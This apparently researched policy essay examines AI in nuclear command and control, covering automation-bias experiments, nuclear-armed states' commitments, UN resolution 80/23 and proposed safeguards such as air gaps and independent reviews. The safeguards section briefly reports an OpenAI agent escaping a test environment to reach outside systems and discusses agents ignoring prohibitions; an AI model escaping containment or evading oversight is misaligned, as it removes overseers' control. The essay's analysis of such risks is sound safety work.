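Decisions depend on beliefs and moral judgment as well as information. Petrov doubted his screens partly because of what he believed about how wars begin. A leader could also refuse to launch on moral grounds, however convincing the evidence looked, and that refusal would protect against a false alarm even if no one detected the error.

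There is good evidence from conventional war that machines shape what commanders see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Using the system, 20 people in an American army corps found targets about as well as a cell with more than 2,000 support staff had in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

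There is less evidence about nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no sign that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into it. This is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's testimony about STRATCOM's plans for AI, which Shanahan quotes. Shanahan worries more about indirect influence. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of troop movements, and the summary could end up in a briefing on nuclear options without anyone mentioning the model. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

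Leaders have always relied on information that other people selected, but AI makes the selection harder to question. A president can ask an analyst what she left out and why, whereas a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Offices that use the same model can also make the same mistakes.

A person with no evidence of a machine's error cannot correct it, even if they distrust machines. Deference matters when the person could have caught the error but trusted the machine and did not look.

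### Experiments on deference

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

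In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the source's extensive testing and training as complete or still under way.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate depended on people's background in AI, meaning how much they knew and had heard about it and how much they had used it. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too confident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

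This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem, because the advice was sometimes correct and changing an answer was often right. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of 5, little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Participants also did not defer to machines in particular, since they changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested. The AI had more influence only when both were still in testing.

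The experiment also does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds had both a shorter time limit and a better-hidden aircraft. In those rounds, participants changed their answers about 4 percentage points more often, whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the results in the table come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

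| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice (95% confidence interval) | 18% (15–21%) | 8% (4–12%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to switch to a wrong answer, which is evidence against the idea that future officers are especially prone to defer to AI. However, the switching figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. They had no reason to change their answer, but they would also have failed to catch its error.

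Identifying aircraft in a survey is also very different from assessing a nuclear attack. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, which would make deference less likely. But a warning officer might rely on a system that had been accurate for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system reliable enough for nuclear use would rarely make mistakes, so its operators would get little practice in catching them.

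Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which are a particular danger when AI filters the warning data.

### When people distrust the machine

People can also reject a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement. Misplaced trust in machines has also killed people. Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents in 2003, which Horowitz and Kahn blame partly on faulty automatic tracking and identification, and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

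*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports on two tabletop exercises with experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis, although younger ones were more inclined to trust AI. Participants also trusted AI advice more when it matched what they already believed, so those leaning towards escalation found an aggressive recommendation easier to accept. These are workshop observations rather than measurements, but they suggest that AI advice may do least to restrain a leader who is already determined to act.

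There is reason to doubt Kahn and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the last row of the table, that distrust was much more common than excessive trust among both cadets and the public. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total for the public, 1,592 rounds, is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%, or about 1,580). The cadets' total matches in the same way. If the count includes rounds in which the AI confirmed a right answer, many of these participants did not reject any advice.

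Distrusting the machine would not make an officer a reliable check on it. An officer who ignored the machine would dismiss its false alarms, but also a correct report that an alarming signal was only sunlight on clouds. To be useful, the officer needs some way to tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice.

### What training and design can do

The cadets came closer to this. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Neither factor had a significant effect in the comparison group. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest this training may explain the result.

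They acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, so they needed advice less, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting statistically for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Giving the training to randomly chosen cadets and comparing their test results with those of the rest would provide more convincing evidence.

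Interface design may also help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged users to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much effort to follow could make misplaced trust more likely. An interface could have officers record their own judgement before seeing the model's output. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, but some still switched to a wrong answer.

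Training and design have less effect if the organisation's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. Neither training nor design can restore data that a filter has removed. Independent verification takes time that a president facing a missile attack may not have.

### What each nuclear-armed state has committed to

Most public statements by nuclear-armed states cover only the launch order, but the American, British and French ones also cover critical steps before it. None of the statements in the table promises that the person deciding will understand the evidence or be able to stop the system.

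| State | Clearest public position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions (2022) | The order and each critical step |
| United Kingdom, France | "Human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action (joint paper with the United States, 2022) | The order and each critical step |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, 2024) | The order |
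| Russia | Replacing the human who decides is "currently impractical" (missile commander, 2024) | The order, for now |
| India | Humans should take the decision (2026) | The order |
| Pakistan | "Human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions (international text, 2024) | The order, and possibly earlier steps |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear official position found | Nothing |

States have discussed in more detail how operators should understand and stop a system for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. According to Su and colleagues' summary of a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, states think operators need "sufficient information" about the weapon and its surroundings, and should be able to exercise judgement and to interrupt or deactivate the system. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control because they worry that it could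 make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human orders it.

The American wording comes from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It includes actions that inform the president's decision, so it can apply to warning and intelligence as well as to the launch. It also covers decisions to end nuclear use. But it does not list the critical actions, so officials could disagree about whether filtering sensor data is one of them. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

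Congress used narrower language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which the Center for AI Policy quotes in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Under that section, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by ..." on using nuclear weapons. It also should not compromise nuclear safeguards by affecting how the weapons function or how crews validate orders. The principle covers carrying out the president's decision but not the information used to make it.

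Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, published *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", a form Congress normally uses to express a view, not to create an enforceable duty.

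Later American statements and proposals keep the principle of human authority but are narrower than the 2022 review. Cotton's March 2025 testimony, under the next administration, kept AI "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights five AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. None is about nuclear command, though the act may contain a smaller change that LawAI did not highlight.

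A more recent bill would go further than section 1638 by setting a binding rule, if Congress passed it. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, the bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, but it would cover only that last step.

Britain and France share the broad American wording through the joint paper, which, as Shanahan points out, does not mention AI. According to Saltini, Britain has separately committed itself to keeping nuclear weapons under human political control. That commitment leaves open how much work machines might do below the political level. French officials have given an assurance that humans will always play a role in nuclear decisions, but this could mean much less than having the final say. The French defence ministry's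 ethics committee has also called for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution" wherever the armed forces use AI, though someone can be responsible for a decision without having understood the evidence for it.

In 2023, Saltini found that Chinese official sources stressed the human role in using weapons but had not addressed AI in nuclear systems. Chinese experts and some officers informally agreed that humans should keep final authority. President Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when he met President Biden in 2024.

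Russia's position is more conditional. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based nuclear missiles, argued in December 2024 that AI was not yet "fully studied and worked out" even for some routine tasks. That objection could stop applying as the technology improves, but he also said that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their "colossal power". In talks on conventional autonomous weapons, Russia has called any notion of "meaningful" human control inappropriate.

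India's position is the newest. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, delivered it to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The quoted statement sets no limits on AI in warning or planning. A year earlier, Su and colleagues had found no clear official Indian position.

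Pakistan's more detailed proposals concern conventional autonomous weapons. It wants restrictions on how they operate and an "effective oversight, investigative and redressal mechanism" in each country.

Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Israel or North Korea in 2025. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for its government to promise anything about who controls them. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that allows pre-emptive nuclear use. Neither state has publicly ruled out automating a launch, but this is not evidence that either has done so.

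## What states have promised together and what they have refused

Several nuclear-armed states have promised, in groups of two or three, that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises are political statements and are not legally binding. In 2025, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a broader United Nations General Assembly text about human control.

### Two agreements among a few states

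Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known joint promise on 16 November 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes them as affirming, in the context of military AI development, that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

This wording covers only the decision, so it allows AI to filter the warning data and write the list of responses. It might even allow an automatic launch system, if switching the system on counted as the decision. The promise included no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office two months later. The promise was still a step for China, which had not addressed the subject in its official sources a year earlier.

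Britain, France and the United States have used broader wording since 2022. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on 31 October on behalf of all three, repeated that they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. So the Trump administration has endorsed this wording, which General Cotton had not repeated in his testimony seven months earlier. But this was a statement to diplomats, and each government can still decide for itself which actions are critical.

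### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico tried to get a commitment from all states. It began consultations in July 2025 and introduced a draft resolution on 30 October in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (United Nations, 2025), Mexico's delegate assured the other members that the draft created no new mechanism or process and had no budgetary implications. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

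A preamble gives the Assembly's reasons, and four operative paragraphs set out what it wants. In these, the Assembly

1. demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons;
2. urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control and specifying that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to inform relevant forums voluntarily about how they are doing it;
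3. stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members;
4. puts the subject on its provisional agenda for 2026.

The first paragraph goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it applies to whole systems, including the sensors and software that produce a warning. It does not ban AI from these systems. A state could let a model read its satellite data and still say that it complied, provided that someone oversaw the model. The resolution does not define control or oversight, so it is unclear how close that oversight would have to be. It is also not legally binding, despite the word "demands".

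The second paragraph would be the hardest to satisfy. "Operationalizing" human control means saying how it works, which a general promise does not do. However, states may withhold whatever would harm their national security, which could be most of the interesting detail. Because the paragraph is about what the systems will do, it would not require a state to build systems that *cannot* start a launch. It may also address only five of the nine nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) uses "nuclear-weapon states" to mean the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If the term has that meaning here, the request leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

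Mexico had weakened its text to win more support. Switzerland praised Mexico for this, while Egypt regretted that much of the original ambition had been lost, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript. Egypt complained that the nuclear-armed states had "elected to turn their back" anyway. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because they consider the risks real.

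### How the nine nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six states with nuclear weapons (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

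The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The reasons for Russia, China and Pakistan in the table come from Mennesson and Harjani's summary, and the others come from the states' own statements.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
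| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in their statements to the committee on other nuclear drafts |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear-armed states |
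| India | Abstained | The subject is complex, its concepts lack an agreed meaning, AI could improve NC3, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text leaves out AI-related nuclear risks beyond NC3, and overlooks differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose |

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a companion resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed that text nor abstained on it, so their difficulty was with the nuclear resolution rather than with the UN discussing military AI. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both. Klare reports that the American delegation, which had supported a similar general text in 2024, now saw the companion resolution as a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control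 over the technology. The United States didn't give that reason for its vote on the nuclear text, but the same concern may have influenced it.

### Why a state might support human control and vote no

The American, British and French complaint accurately describes the text. The preamble mentions opportunities for AI only in nuclear disarmament, such as helping to verify it. It doesn't mention that AI might reduce false alarms.

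Other states also thought the text gave too little weight to AI's benefits, but did not vote against it. Switzerland wanted more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. This complaint can explain why a government was dissatisfied with the text, but hardly why it voted against a demand for human control rather than abstaining.

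Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at the Indian think tank ORF, similarly attributes the votes to a wish to avoid commitments that could become strategic constraints. Both explanations infer motives that no government has admitted to, but they fit the difference in wording. The three Western powers promise human involvement in *critical* actions and choose which actions count as critical. The resolution calls for control and oversight of entire systems, including functions these powers may want to automate, such as rerouting messages around a damaged link. A government could therefore make the promise sincerely and still reject the resolution.

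A government might also have objected to publishing its policy in detail because secrecy about how a command system works makes the system harder to attack. Of the reasons states gave, Pakistan's point about disclosure comes closest to this objection.

Russia objects to the forum. Only the nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, so it makes some sense for them to discuss those systems with each other before drafting rules. But the other states would also suffer from a nuclear war started by mistake, and under Russia's approach they would have to wait for a discussion that the nuclear-armed states could postpone indefinitely.

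The resolution's text partly supports India's complaint about unclear concepts. The preamble refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design". Automation bias is an error made by a machine's users, so the drafters seem to have confused it with an error in the software. Switzerland abstained in a separate vote on this paragraph, partly because the paragraph appeared to mix ordinary digital faults with those specific to AI. India could still have welcomed the resolution's third paragraph, which calls for the common understandings that India said were lacking.

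Pakistan wanted the text to cover more. A resolution confined to NC3 does not cover AI that helps find another country's mobile missiles or guides a conventional missile towards a base near that country's nuclear headquarters. Pakistan had faced an attack of the second kind seven months earlier.

The vote also led India to clarify its position. Explaining its abstention on 3 November 2025, India's delegate told the committee that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons. India repeated this position there in October 2026.

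### Conferences and summits in 2026

Some of the forums the resolution relied on achieved little in 2026. The NPT's review conference failed in May. In October 2025, Britain, France and the United States had said they aimed to make it a success, though in the same statement they accused an unnamed nuclear-weapon state of a "significant and opaque build-up" of its arsenal.

Talks about military AI continued elsewhere. The companion resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to give the First Committee a factual summary of them. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, started a new forum in October. These meetings can clarify terms such as "oversight" but cannot bind the governments that attend.

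AI in nuclear command was also on the First Committee's provisional agenda that autumn, as the fourth paragraph of resolution 80/23 required. Another vote would show whether any nuclear-armed state had changed its position. In 2025 the United States asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to introduce them only every two or three years, to avoid repeating the same arguments.

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Unlike a declaration, a channel could let one government tell the other during a crisis that what it was seeing was an accident caused by an AI malfunction. This would help only if the channel covered military systems and the message reached the right people quickly, as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently did not.

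Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the most prominent meeting of the year. Its full English text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. The first three are about reforming the UN, supplying more refined fuel, and protecting state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

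The declaration does not mention AI, nuclear command or human control. Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear use with Biden two years earlier, and repeating that endorsement in Shenzhen would have committed Russia to it too. The omission does not cancel the earlier promise. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, which falls well short of agreeing on what they should be.

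The promised dialogue has no timetable. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The three leaders did not announce negotiations to replace New START. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Risk reduction may be an easier subject, because a smaller arsenal doesn't make China any safer from a false alarm. If the three governments put AI on the agenda, they would be having the kind of discussion Russia wanted before the General Assembly took up the matter, though without the other six nuclear-armed states.

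All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty had 74 members in October 2025. Britain, France and the United States maintain that it does not change their legal obligations, so its members' calls for limits on AI do not bind any nuclear-armed state.

### How much declarations are worth

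Supporters of declarations argue that even declarations can build a norm, a shared expectation that governments face consequences for violating. Mennesson and Harjani see resolution 80/23 this way. They think it gives later negotiators a reference point and a place to meet, and that binding limits on the nuclear-armed states were never realistic.

This could happen in steps. Two leaders make a promise. The General Assembly quotes it and, as the preamble of resolution 80/23 does, urges other states to make similar ones. Governments that have said nothing then face pressure to state a position. Once they have all done so, a general or contractor who proposes an automatic launch system has to explain why the country should break its promise.

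Some evidence supports the early steps. India stated its position when it explained its vote, and three of the governments that voted no restated their support for human control as they did so. They might have made the same statements without Mexico's resolution. There is no public evidence for the last step, in which a promise changes what a military builds or buys.

A vote can also weaken a norm. Before 2025, observers could point to similar statements by several nuclear powers as a sign of agreement. Now six nuclear-armed states are also on record as voting against human control and oversight. Their reasons were more complicated than opposition to human control, but a government that wanted to automate more of its nuclear command and control could cite the vote.

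Sceptics say that the declarations focus on the wrong use of AI. A government that never planned to automate the launch decision gives up nothing by promising to leave it to humans. AI is more likely to be used in warning, intelligence and planning. The next table shows how the joint texts apply to an automatic launch and to two of these more likely uses.

| Text | A computer orders a launch by itself | AI filters the warning data | AI writes the president's options |
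|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Ruled out, unless switching the system on counts as the human decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| American, British and French formula (restated 2025) | Ruled out, with the same doubt | A human must be involved if filtering is a critical action | A human must be involved if writing options is a critical action |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025, not binding) | Ruled out | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed with human oversight |
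| Shenzhen declaration (2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The sceptics are right about the Biden–Xi statement and the Shenzhen declaration, which do not limit the uses in the last two columns. Their case is weaker for the other two texts, which could apply to filtering and planning but depend on terms that the governments have not defined.

A promise that requires no change today may also become useful later. If a state came to fear for its retaliatory forces, it would be more tempted to automate launch, and holding it to an existing promise would be easier than obtaining a new one. The gaps matter for the same reason. Russia's missile commander has ruled out replacing the human, but only for now, and its government has not joined either of the two small agreements.

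Even a strong norm would be hard to verify. Other governments can detect a nuclear test and count missile silos from space, but they cannot see whether a warning centre has started to rely on a model, so a state could break its promise about filtering without anyone noticing. ORF's analysts report that non-nuclear states worry about this. The analysts consider the resolution constructive, yet they urge India to avoid "doctrinal rigidity" on AI because its rivals may not wait. Many governments probably reason the same way, and they have little reason to change their minds while nobody can check whether others keep their promises.

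The American delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that nuclear disarmament was not being held up by "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The promises states have made about AI in nuclear command lack detail. If a government published which steps in its own system need a human, and what that person must be able to see, its rivals and its own officers could hold it to a specific commitment. The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 comes closest to asking for this, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

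## Safeguards that have been proposed and how they could be checked

Researchers, campaigners and former officials have proposed safeguards that are more specific than most government promises. Some would stop a computer from launching weapons. Others would keep a model's mistakes from misleading the people in charge, or give those people more time to decide. Nearly all would slow the military somewhat or cost it money, and very few would let a rival check that a state had adopted them.

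A joint project is trying to turn such ideas into a list of policies. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* announcement names its partners as the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a group of several hundred past and present European leaders. The partners will test the policies in exercises based on the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* description. They call earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot", but the description does not yet list any of their own.

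### Banning a computer from launching

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration that Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in Rome in July, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The word "reckless" leaves most of the difficult questions open, including whether AI may filter warning data. In 2023, some members of the US Congress proposed a narrower bill that would forbid spending federal money on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon.

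A ban would have to stop machines from deciding whether to strike or choosing the target, rather than prohibit all autonomy, because every ballistic missile steers itself after launch. Su and colleagues would also cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call an uncrewed nuclear bomber a conventional aircraft. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is allegedly developing, would be a hard case. A person would presumably order its launch, but the drone is slow enough that it could still be on its way after the crisis had ended. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but it arrives within about half an hour.

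The United States says it has no intention of automating a launch, so it would give up little by accepting a ban on doing so. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would give up a way to retaliate after their deaths.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have let a machine make the most important decision of his life. That is probably true of most leaders in ordinary times, but Soviet leaders who feared a first strike did consider a fully automatic system.

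AI companies could refuse to supply models for launch decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a workshop held that February, recommends such voluntary limits. A supplier may know more about how a military uses its model than any foreign government does. However, the military could switch to another supplier or to a model anyone can download.

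### Separating AI from the launch system

A physical barrier works even if a model does not follow its instructions. Shanahan warns that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, will be much harder than assigning them tasks. One answer is an air gap, meaning no cable or radio link connects the launch computers to any network that runs AI, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed air gaps as a way to stop an agent from spreading between systems.

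In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems, which made the need for safeguards more pressing. The incident shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, but the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cautions that it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command. The commentary recommends several layers of barriers.

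With an air gap, engineers have to bring in every software update by hand, and the launch network cannot use AI to reroute messages around damage. The gap would also conflict with the Pentagon's strategy for joint command, in which integrating NC3 with other networks is one of five priorities (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Excluding AI from nuclear forces entirely would have greater drawbacks, since it would rule out uses such as predictive maintenance, for which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes real benefits.

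Stuxnet damaged an Iranian nuclear facility despite an air gap, so an air gap does not guarantee protection. It also cannot stop people from acting on an AI's errors. A president could order a launch after reading a mistaken AI summary, even if the AI had no connection to the launch system.

Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. These actions are hard to identify, since there is little reason to expect a program to foresee inadvertent escalation better than people do. A firebreak that blocked only a short list of actions, such as sending any message on the launch network, would be more reliable but cover less.

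The Federation of American Scientists uses the same word for an administrative rule against "function creep", the gradual spread of a tool into more sensitive work. For example, a base might install software to predict which missiles need repair. Commanders might then use its forecasts to report how many missiles are ready, and planners might use those reports to assign targets. AI would then affect targeting, although nobody had decided that it should. Under the proposed rule, each new use would need its own review, tests and authorisation. The rule would add some delay and paperwork, and it would only work if someone noticed that the use had changed.

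### Catching a model's errors

A second warning channel without AI could expose a model's false alarm if the two rarely made the same mistake. The military would have to pay for two sets of software, displays and trained crews, and decide in advance what to do when the channels disagreed. A government could let either channel trigger reversible steps, such as sending bombers into the air, but require warnings from both before anyone recommends a launch. Under that rule, it could still lose its silo missiles to an attack that one channel missed.

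Modernisation may make a simple, independent channel harder to keep. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* recommends that modernisation emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War systems. New designs could include such a channel, but someone would have to plan and fund it.

Testing could catch some errors before a model enters service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that five American agencies write a common method for assessing risk, and calls for deception tests and trials with tired operators. The 2026 workshop report adds that evaluators should look for drift, a change in a model's performance over time, and should judge the people and the model as a team. Its participants called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks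 and unexpectedly poor at others, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

Thorough testing would leave the military with older software. If a developer released a new version every three months and testing took nine, three newer versions would be out by the time each one entered service. Crews would have to accept this or use untested versions. Even nine months of testing could not show that a system met the numerical limit on accidental launches that some people have proposed.

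The Federation's memo proposes that STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office carry out the assessments, because STRATCOM knows how crews would use the system. But STRATCOM is the main advocate of AI in nuclear command, so it would be partly judging its own plans.

Fail-safe reviews offer a more independent model. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) calls a system fail-safe if the breakdown of one part does not lead to catastrophe. The US Air Force was using the term by 1958 for bombers that would take off on an alert but not continue to their targets without a further order. The United States is the only state known to have comprehensively reviewed such safeguards, first in 1990–92 and again starting in 2022. Congress ordered both reviews and assigned them to people who had access to secret information but were not part of the nuclear forces.

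The first review led the US Navy to add coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s. The second ended shortly before President Trump took office in 2025, and by that October his administration had said nothing publicly about the results. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models and attacks on their data. The European Leadership Network's commentary adds that states should repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

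A review requires little from the military beyond access and staff time, unless it recommends expensive changes. However, other states have to take the result on trust. Berghofer suggests that governments publish how their safeguards work without revealing secrets, as France does in its defence code. The code separates the chain that keeps the weapons secure from the chain that carries out orders. Berghofer concedes that Russia and China might not do the same.

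Su and colleagues also mention a shutdown mechanism, based on a commitment AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 to halt models whose risks become intolerable. Switching off a warning model during a crisis would help only if the crew could still do the work without it.

### Helping people disagree with the machine

The 2025 workshop participants worried that officers would lose this ability as they came to rely on AI. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends maintaining human skills and training operators to think critically about AI under stress. Regular drills with the model switched off would meet part of this recommendation, but they would take up training time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the US State Department, proposes extending AI training to policymakers and diplomats.

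According to the European Leadership Network, leaders need to know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to ignore it. Shanahan's proposal that analysts disclose their use of generative AI would meet the first condition. But if most intelligence reports come to involve AI, readers will learn very little from a label that says only that AI was used. A more useful label would identify which findings came from a model and what data the model had left out.

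A confident speaker can mislead a meeting much as a fluent AI model can. At a workshop described in the European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did. The organisers concluded that nuclear decisions should be made in a setting that exposes bias. An interface could do this by showing the model's conclusion alongside the best evidence against it. Reading both would take longer, which is a serious drawback when a president has only a few minutes.

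The United States already vets everyone with nuclear duties for reliability. In an essay for the 2026 workshop, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that this vetting should take account of AI, because some people have reportedly changed their behaviour after interacting with AI systems.

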